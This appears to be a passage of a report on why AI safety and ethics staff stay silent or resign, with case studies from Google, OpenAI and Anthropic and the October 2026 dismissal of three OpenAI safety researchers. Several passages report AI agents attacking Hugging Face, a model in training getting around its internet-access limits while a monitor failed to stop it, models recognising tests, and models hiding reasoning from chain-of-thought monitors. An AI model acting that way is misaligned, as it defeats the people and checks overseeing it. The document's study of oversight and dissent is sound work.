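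Her interviews at the company include some closer parallels to dissent. One product development team had an assignment that served the manufacturer's needs and not its customers'. Several members wanted to proceed without asking questions because they feared getting their "hands slapped". In a management team, people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought, as Prendergast's model of yes-men would predict.

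### Ethics staff and the pressure to launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people about what happens when someone tries to apply ethical principles to AI products. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four worked in machine learning and had no special responsibility for ethics.

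Ethics staff met little open hostility, and product teams usually said they wanted to help. Sam (the names are pseudonyms) remembered no antagonism at all, "just this pressure to get this thing out". But the staff had no authority to insist on changes, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the schedule and the money. Morgan, who had worked as both an engineer and an ethics specialist, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team when an ethical problem got in the way of a launch, because nobody at the top had an incentive to. Product teams often asked for advice only after training a model, when any serious change would cause a delay.

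Companies judged their teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff found it hard to compete with those numbers. James, an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged, had to find proof that the company would lose more money by letting the platform do harm than by restricting it. The evidence had to be so concrete that he compared the task to predicting the future, and he never saw any that was good enough. An evaluator at a frontier company who warns of a catastrophe is in a worse position, because nothing like it has happened yet.

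Product teams had some fair complaints too. When ethics staff recommended tools for checking whether a model worked equally well for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Siva, a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team, rightly said that a small team could not audit everything the company made. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the business for racial bias.

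Frequent reorganisations made the work harder. James had three bosses in three months, so he couldn't find out what the company had already tried. Ethics staff without formal power relied on people they knew, and each reorganisation could separate them from the managers and engineers they had won over. When OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team among other teams in 2026, the evaluators may have lost some of this informal influence, even if the company kept all their tasks.

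Some interviewees found ways to be heard. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This works well when a harm is also a defect, such as a model performing badly for some users. It is less useful to someone who thinks the product should not exist, and several interviewees gave an example of a feature where the right solution was not to use AI at all.

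Ali and colleagues mainly conclude that companies left individuals to bear the risk of raising harms. Where no procedure required a team to look for problems, an employee who mentioned one was personally responsible for delaying the launch. Sam said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left because he expected to be the one who noticed a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he saw nothing that would protect him.

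Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose widely reported departure from Google had become a warning to ethics staff elsewhere.

A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment of a product's likely effects at the start of development and sent sensitive cases to a committee, and they usually approved of this. Formal safety reviews at frontier companies probably also reduce the personal risk of reporting a dangerous result, but not the risk of disputing the decision that follows.

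### Which concerns seem worth mentioning

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines what gives people a "license to critique", meaning the freedom to raise concerns that a company's official guidelines don't list. Companies rarely let outsiders watch their staff discuss the ethics of a product, so the researchers had teams play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*. Players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss the harm that could result. The 16 players came from three teams at two companies and from a group of activists. After the game, the researchers interviewed all but one of them separately about how it compared with real discussions at work.

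One participant, who belonged to a team that advises a large technology company on the ethics of its products, said that there had to be a "significant enough concern" before she would start a conversation about it. A reviewer who objected to everything would soon lose her audience, but as in the pilot-selection experiment, facts that seem minor on their own can settle a question once people pool them. If five reviewers each have a doubt about a model that they think is too small to mention, the company will not find out that there are five doubts.

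Colleagues' enthusiasm also kept people quiet. An employee of a media streaming company described large meetings where someone presented a new technology and the chat filled with thumbs-ups and praise. She found it hard to object, and said that a plain no "just makes everybody frustrated". She faced something like the unanimous majority in Asch's conformity experiments, except that her colleagues presumably meant what they said and nobody was trying to silence her. Such meetings must be common at a company that hires people for their devotion to its mission.

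A woman at the technology company had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to be a "team player" by saving her disagreements for the matters she felt most strongly about. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked on AI fairness feared others would call them troublemakers, a word business students had also used in 2003. That research also found that a checklist could help by giving employees an official reason to raise the issues on it.

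A formal review based on a checklist can protect a person who raises a concern on the list, but it can also make other concerns seem irrelevant. Participants said that their companies' ethics forms contained narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, and that discussions quickly turned to technical solutions. Colleagues could dismiss a broader worry as "out of scope" without having to say that it was wrong. When someone at the streaming company brought up the effect of large language models on the climate, people ignored it because they had been told to use the models. At a frontier company that tests whether its models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, an evaluator might find it easy to report either danger but awkward to ask whether the company should build the next model.

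People were also careful about who was listening. During the game, one participant talked about surveillance software on employees' laptops and the exploitation of workers, subjects she would not have raised in front of managers. Another felt more comfortable because nothing he said could affect his next pay cheque. A third discussed privacy and fairness with everyone on her team, but talked about machines replacing workers only with those she knew would be sympathetic. Members of the ethics advisory team, who played with their own manager present, said they did not censor themselves, though that answer may itself have been cautious.

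Status made it easier to object. A very senior employee joked about being willing to talk about anything, but admitted they had perhaps been more cautious when younger. A non-engineer said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was hers. These interviews suggest that highly respected researchers are more likely to say what they think, which is a reason to have sceptics among them, in addition to the one from Che and Kartik's model.

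Only 12 of the players worked for companies, and the researchers warn against applying the results directly elsewhere.

### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four participants would not let the researchers record them. Contracts like those that former OpenAI employees complained about in 2024 can stop people from talking even after they leave. The sample therefore probably leaves out the most frightened staff, but also people with no complaints, who had little reason to spend an hour describing obstacles to their work. Nobody can tell from such a sample what share of ethics staff feel at risk. The teams that played the card game already discussed ethics together, and a team in which nobody dared to do so was unlikely to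 volunteer.

The people who do take part know what they feared, but they do not know what would have happened if they had spoken up. They also may not fully know their own motives, and some may say that objecting would have been pointless because that is easier to admit than fear. Interviewees also see only part of how leaders make decisions. If a manager considers a warning carefully but rejects it for good reasons that he cannot share, the person who gave it may believe that he ignored it.

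Both studies of AI staff predate the frontier companies' current size and most of the procedures and pay packages their safety staff now have. An anonymous survey of everyone in a safety role at one company, including recent leavers, would be better evidence, especially if it covered what happened to people who spoke up as well as why others did not.

### The incentives against dissent, in order of support

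The list below ranks five incentives by the strength of the evidence for them, not by the size of their effect. For example, losing a job may hurt someone more than being thought gloomy for years, wherever the two rank.

1. A reputation for being negative or disloyal has the best support. It was the most common fear in the 2003 interviews, and people in the AI industry described it in almost the same words. The fear is also realistic, since managers gave lower ratings to challengers at real restaurants and in experiments. An employee can acquire such a reputation without breaking a rule or making an enemy, and she has nothing specific to appeal against.

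2. Futility comes next. A quarter of the 2003 interviewees thought that speaking up would make no difference. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that a feeling of powerlessness also plays a key part in silence, according to a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. Burris's experiments suggest that these people are partly right, because managers were less willing to adopt challengers' ideas. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

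3. Fear of retaliation is well documented as a fear. Nine of the 40 people in the 2003 study mentioned it, and so did several of the ethics staff. These studies give no reliable figure for how often companies dismiss or demote people for raising concerns. Low ratings for challengers could lead to lost pay or promotions, but a low rating is hard to distinguish from an honest opinion of someone's work. Employees may overestimate the danger because they hear about a colleague's dismissal and not about the many objections that had no consequences.

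4. Metrics and deadlines that reward launches were a central complaint in the AI interviews, and the players of the card game also described pressure of time. The evidence comes from a few dozen people at large technology companies. These incentives mostly affect the product managers and executives who would have to act on a warning, and so they discourage safety staff indirectly, by making a warning seem useless.

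5. Unvested equity has the weakest support. These are shares that an employee receives only if she stays for a set time, so she loses them if she resigns or the company dismisses her. They do not appear among the reasons that Milliken and colleagues recorded or the obstacles that Ali and colleagues describe. The argument for including them rests on the sums involved, which at Anthropic could make many of the staff millionaires. Shares that an employee already owns outright may have the opposite effect if she can sell them, because a person who no longer needs a salary can afford to be called a troublemaker.

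## Case reports: safety and ethics staff who left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Most people who spoke to researchers about AI ethics work did so under pseudonyms, so nobody could ask their employers for their side. A public resignation identifies the person and the company, and the company usually responds. Public resignations are also the best evidence of whether staff who break with an AI company have rejected its mission, or still believe in it and have concluded that the company does not.

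### Google and a paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several others, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They argued that training such models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed racist and sexist views from web text, and that readers could mistake the models' fluency for understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

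That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree a date to leave. She also sent an angry email to an internal list for women in AI research and their allies, criticising how the company treated them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, and cited that email as the reason for making it immediate. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her, and Platformer also calls it a firing. She had offered to leave on certain terms, but Google could have kept negotiating if it had wanted her to stay.

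Google said it objected to the paper's quality. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had sent it for internal review a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google had often approved papers on less than two weeks' notice. An academic conference accepted the paper, but that doesn't refute Dean's criticisms.

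Google locked Mitchell out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. If both accounts are true, she was both preparing a complaint and breaking security rules. A company can hardly exempt employees with grievances from its data rules, but an employee who leaves all her evidence on company computers may lose access to it when she needs it.

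More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. After an internal review, Google promised to handle sensitive departures differently and put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its responsible AI research. Gebru founded an independent research institute.

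Gebru and Mitchell thought Google no longer wanted the work it had hired them to do, but neither was rejecting its mission to organise the world's information. The paper criticised a research strategy, and the dispute soon shifted to whether an ethics team could publish criticism of a technology its employer planned to sell.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a deal it had signed with the Pentagon. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, the deal permitted "killer drones". Someone can object to such a deal and still want the company to build very capable AI.

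### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, which Lawfare calls no trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist. Both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately and moved its work to other research groups.

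Leike gave his reasons on the social network X, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported them the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He also said his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

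This complaint is easier to check than most because OpenAI had made a public promise. The team reportedly never received the promised 20% of computing power. The original pledge spread the computing over four years, so a shortfall in the first year did not strictly break it, but this is a weak defence because OpenAI then closed the team.

Lawfare's opinion article concludes that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI still tested its models for dangerous abilities, and it is natural to merge a team that has just lost both its leaders. Leike had said only that safety had fallen behind products.

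Platformer sees a pattern in such cases, which it had also observed at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of them complain in public, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A company can have a good reason to break up a team, because a safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may learn of problems earlier. But the company loses a senior person whose job is to demand resources for safety, although Leike had that job and still could not get them.

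Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting the part of its mission that he had joined to work on. He evidently did not oppose all frontier AI development, since he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving.

### Shares in exchange for silence

Ethics staff who spoke to researchers seldom mentioned shares as a reason for keeping quiet, but OpenAI's exit papers tied departing employees' shares directly to their silence. Since at least 2019, the company had asked people who left to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which often made up most of their pay. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

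Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose their vested shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth, but he refused to sign and described the terms to Vox, a news site.

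OpenAI backed down within days of Vox's article in May. Altman acknowledged that the agreements were a problem and promised to revise them, according to a summary of the article on Longterm Wiki. He said he was embarrassed, had not known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman had signed them, though that does not prove he had noticed the clause. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and OpenAI removed non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

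OpenAI's threat to take people's equity may have worked even if the company never carried it out. If nearly everyone signed, OpenAI had no need to act on the threat, and the public may have heard only from the few who were willing to defy it.

Employers have a case for non-disparagement agreements, partly because they often cannot answer criticism without disclosing confidential facts. Many offer departing employees extra money to sign one, but OpenAI's agreement put at risk pay that people had already earned. After OpenAI withdrew it, former employees still had a separate duty of confidentiality. A former evaluator could now call OpenAI reckless, but could not publish the test result that had led her to think so. Some former employees may also have stayed cautious because people who leave a private company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company allows.

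Kokotajlo had tried to change OpenAI from within. In October 2026 New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) gives a long Chinese-language account of the interviews. Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, and then did nothing. This is harder to fight than open hostility, because an employee whose boss agrees with her has nothing left to argue about. She also cannot tell whether the agreement is insincere or her boss does agree but has to weigh other things.

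Of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo came closest to rejecting the mission. He described the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt. They say they must first become powerful and will then use that power to make AI safe, but they become powerful by advancing the technology they say is dangerous. As long as they have competitors, they can keep postponing repayment. This is an objection to the strategy of building frontier AI in order to steer it, so it applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

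### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo helped organise "Right to Warn", a June 2024 open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter opened by affirming the benefits that AI could bring, so it did not reject the mission. It asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
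- let staff report such concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had also created a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The hotline partly meets the letter's second request, which was for reports to reach people outside the company as well.

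Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth request, because somebody has to decide when the other channels have failed. An evaluator may be just as sure of a warning the board rejected for good reasons as of one it never read. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should try a company's process first once it had an adequate one, but they did not say who would judge whether it was adequate.

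Platformer found few specifics in the signatories' charges and expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI risk. It also complained that such letters include little about what safe development would look like in practice. That is a reasonable criticism of the letter as an argument about AI, but the signatories were asking for permission to give the evidence, so the letter didn't need to include it.

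### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until 9 February 2026, when he posted the resignation letter he had sent to colleagues. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he did not specify why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

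Sharma did not name a decision, manager or earlier complaint in his letter, so Anthropic had little to answer and nobody else could check his account. He also wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He seems to have accepted Anthropic's values but doubted that people under such pressure could live by them, though readers could interpret the letter to support almost any view of the company. The letter does not show whether he ever warned Anthropic or, if he did, whether the company ignored him.

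Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI since 2024, gave much more specific reasons when she announced her resignation in the New York Times that same week, as the company began to put ads in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot so freely that OpenAI now held an unprecedented "archive of human candor", which advertisers could use to manipulate them. OpenAI said it would label the ads and would not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules, but she worried that once OpenAI depended on the revenue, it would have strong reasons to relax them, as she thought Facebook had done with its early promises about privacy.

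Hitzig's objection was a prediction about incentives, so no audit of the ads as they were in February could refute it. OpenAI could have answered it by giving up control over the rules, for instance to an outside body, but its assurances were about its own future conduct. Hitzig did not consider advertising wrong in itself. She wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, which puts her among those who thought the company had departed from its mission.

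OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its Mission Alignment team around this time, 16 months after forming it, and moved its members to other groups. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, presents this as another removal of people responsible for safety. The blog is a weak source for the team's purpose and OpenAI's motive, and the transfers could also have been part of an ordinary reorganisation.

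### David Robinson and the missing engineers

David Robinson's resignation is the best documented of 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, longer than most of its staff. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he called the company's safety culture broken.

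Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its faults in use and then fixing them. He told an interviewer in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that this had worked well for chatbots but works badly for agents that act in the world, because a serious enough failure may leave nobody able to fix it. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that the culture behind the method begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

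Robinson gave two examples. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company then improved its security, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. Monitoring software alerted the staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. He argued that in a nuclear power station, a second and a third safeguard would catch a mistake like that.

According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with professional experience in keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor or preventing a financial collapse. He conceded that the need for such experience was new, since the systems of six months earlier had been much less dangerous.

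One person cannot know the career history of everyone in a large company, but OpenAI could refute the claim by naming a single such colleague. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that summer and autumn, which fairly answers the suggestion that the company never stops, but the reply does not address who works there.

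A company that selects hard for belief in its mission may end up short of experience. An engineer who has spent 20 years investigating aircraft crashes may have no opinion about AGI and would do poorly in a culture interview. Her knowledge might also transfer less well than Robinson hopes, because aviation engineers learned from many accidents with machines they understood. He seems aware of this, since he asked for new science as well as new colleagues. He argued that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a more capable model will behave well when it isn't being watched, and models are getting better at recognising a test.

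Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in hiring and culture. He decided against it because he and his colleagues went from launch to launch with hardly any time to think about such changes, let alone make them. The interviews with ethics staff suggested that deadlines silence them indirectly, by making product managers unwilling to listen. By Robinson's account, deadlines also affect safety staff directly, by keeping them too busy writing the next safety report to ask whether the reports are enough.

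He hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* notes that critics have accused some who resigned publicly of joining a coordinated effort to turn people against AI, which those accused deny. The firm's involvement does not affect whether a monitor failed to shut a model down.

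Robinson praised his former colleagues, who "work hard, and try to make good choices", and still believes in the technology. He joined OpenAI to build tools that would help people with their work and plans. He faults the company more for keeping the habits of a start-up after its products had become dangerous than for abandoning its purpose. His criticism has not obviously changed anything yet. OpenAI had begun to rewrite its safety rules in August, two months before he resigned.

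### Believers who stopped trusting the company

The people New York Magazine interviewed left in different years and for different reasons, including fear of losing control of AI, opposition to military work, and a belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. In 不懂经's reading, they had all known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

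Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including a period on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that company too. He said OpenAI dwelt on the enormous benefits of AI and so tended to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, he said, talked about the risks far more, but it also needed a story in which its competitors were irresponsible and it therefore had to keep up with them. He ended up accepting neither company's justification for building frontier AI.

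Others continued working on the same problems elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies, because he did not think they should audit themselves. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, felt that the debate had split between present harms such as bias and the distant prospect of extinction, and had neglected what would happen to people's jobs before then.

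Almost everyone in these cases sincerely passed whatever test of belief the company had set. They still dissented, and several gave that belief as their reason for leaving. Leike and Hitzig judged OpenAI by the purpose for which they had joined it. An employee who had never cared about that purpose might have stayed, collected her shares and said nothing. So the cases count against the idea that believers make docile safety staff. They don't show that believers see problems as early as sceptics would, since most of these people worked at their company for years before breaking with it.

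### Dissenters who leave no record

These departures are a poor guide to how often dissent fails. Suppose that at each of two companies, 100 safety staff think a decision is dangerous. At the first company, all 100 tell their managers, who change course or give a convincing answer in 90 cases. The other ten staff resign in public. At the second company, 90 are too frightened to speak, and the ten who do speak are rebuffed and resign in public. Newspapers would print ten resignation letters from each company, all describing leaders who did not listen, even though speaking up succeeded nine times out of ten at the first company and never at the second.

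Dissenters who get their way seldom have a reason to go to the press, and often couldn't do so without disclosing confidential discussions. The company is also reluctant to announce that it nearly released something dangerous before an evaluator dissuaded it. Dissenters who stay silent are even harder to count, but some evidence of them emerged when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that one employee wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat that the New York Times saw. Until then, few people outside the company had heard such opinions.

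Some people leave without explaining why, and reporters may take little interest in them. The newsletter writer Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that the press prefers stories about people who move from one AI company to another and overlooks those who leave the industry for good. People who speak out are generally secure enough to do so, while someone whose visa depends on her job, or who has few savings, may share Robinson's opinion of OpenAI and keep it to herself.

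OpenAI's exit agreements also distorted the record. Staff who left before May 2024 and signed one could not criticise the company or disclose that they had promised not to. Public criticism has risen since then partly because OpenAI released them from that promise, so the rise alone does not show that the company has got worse. Nor should the earlier silence be taken as a sign that staff were content.

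A single case is enough to prove some claims. One set of exit papers, for example, proved that OpenAI tied vested equity to silence, regardless of how many employees were content. But claims about how often leaders ignore warnings need a count of all the warnings, including the ones they acted on. OpenAI has had its hotline since 2024 and presumably knows how many concerns staff have raised on it and what became of each. Those figures would be better evidence of how often leaders ignore warnings than more resignation letters would be.

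## Case report: OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the same time. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but it has not told the public what the information was. The three believe they lost their jobs for pressing the company on safety. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say who is right, but the two sides have published enough to show where they disagree.

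### The researchers and their work

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their careers in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who test them. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She also coined the term "pacing", which was later used in the 2026 petition.

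Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve this way of monitoring models. They feared that companies would build models that did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

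Their jobs involved a lot of contact with outsiders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni was promoting a similar proposal inside OpenAI.

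All three were open about their opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, collected some of their posts from shortly before their dismissal. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His remark has become awkward for OpenAI, but it is also some evidence in the company's favour, because he had evidently criticised his employer in public without losing his job.

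### From a leak to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak.

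According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team then called in several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker and wanted to see their conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

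*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. The three researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI responded in a memo to staff, then in a public statement on 9 October.

### The two accounts

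The dispute covers four subjects:

| Subject | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside evaluators | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only offence | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent | Both sides agree that there was contact over Signal. They dispute whether it broke the rules |
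| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | Both sides agree that she had access. OpenAI has not explained what she did wrong |
| The leak to The Information | The statement of 9 October does not mention it | All three deny it, as does Greenblatt | Nobody has publicly identified the source |
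| A shared board-level memo | The statement of 9 October does not mention it | They heard of the allegation only as a rumour, and believe it rests on a mistake | The public does not know which memo it was or who shared it |

OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but when Forlini asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's paraphrase, the company told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the access was not the problem. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with an email, though she says she shared nothing from it.

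OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest reply in a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed. They wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They said they were very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, but had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The letter touches on all four subjects in the table, so the breach must be either something else or a more serious version of one of them. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations.

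OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is a good reason not to tell the public what the three did, but it doesn't explain why, by their account, the company never gave them a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. A company that expects a lawsuit may avoid putting its reasons in writing, and one that is still looking for a leaker may not want to reveal how it investigates. Either would be ordinary caution, and outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the accusation was true.

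### Evidence for and against retaliation

The choice of people looks bad for OpenAI, because it dismissed three of its best-known internal critics together, and two of them had just helped outsiders investigate its most serious incident. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak believes the company dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

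On the other hand, there had been a real leak, and the company questioned other people about it too. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on pacing. If OpenAI were dismissing people simply for thinking that AI is moving too fast, it could have dismissed hundreds more. The three worked more closely with outside groups than most of the signatories did, which suggests that contact with outsiders puts an employee at greater risk than an opinion does. However, a company that wanted to silence its critics would only need to dismiss three prominent ones.

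It is also possible that the three broke a rule and that OpenAI punished them for their views. Korbak says that Silicon Valley regards disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". If many OpenAI staff use them but only outspoken safety researchers lose their jobs over it, the dismissals are retaliation even though the researchers broke a rule. Checking this would require comparing these cases with those of employees who handled information in the same way but had never criticised the company. OpenAI's security team may have the records to do this, but nobody outside the company does.

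### An appeal to the mission

The three do not reject OpenAI's mission. They wrote that it had been "central to our lives", that they had acted in line with it, and that they were proud of their work. They urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". Balesni was using his estimate of the danger to argue for a safer way of building the technology, though an outright opponent of the company might give the same estimate.

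They made modest requests, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. A research leader replied that the company strongly agreed. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and Kokotajlo had described the company as habitually agreeing with critics and then doing nothing. But the three also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside groups, and anyone at the company can check whether OpenAI issues them.

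The three researchers believed in OpenAI's mission but still lost the company's trust. OpenAI never suggested that they lacked conviction, and it praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" in the same statement in which it defended dismissing them. OpenAI says they failed in how they handled information, which an interview about the mission would not have tested.

### Secrets worth keeping

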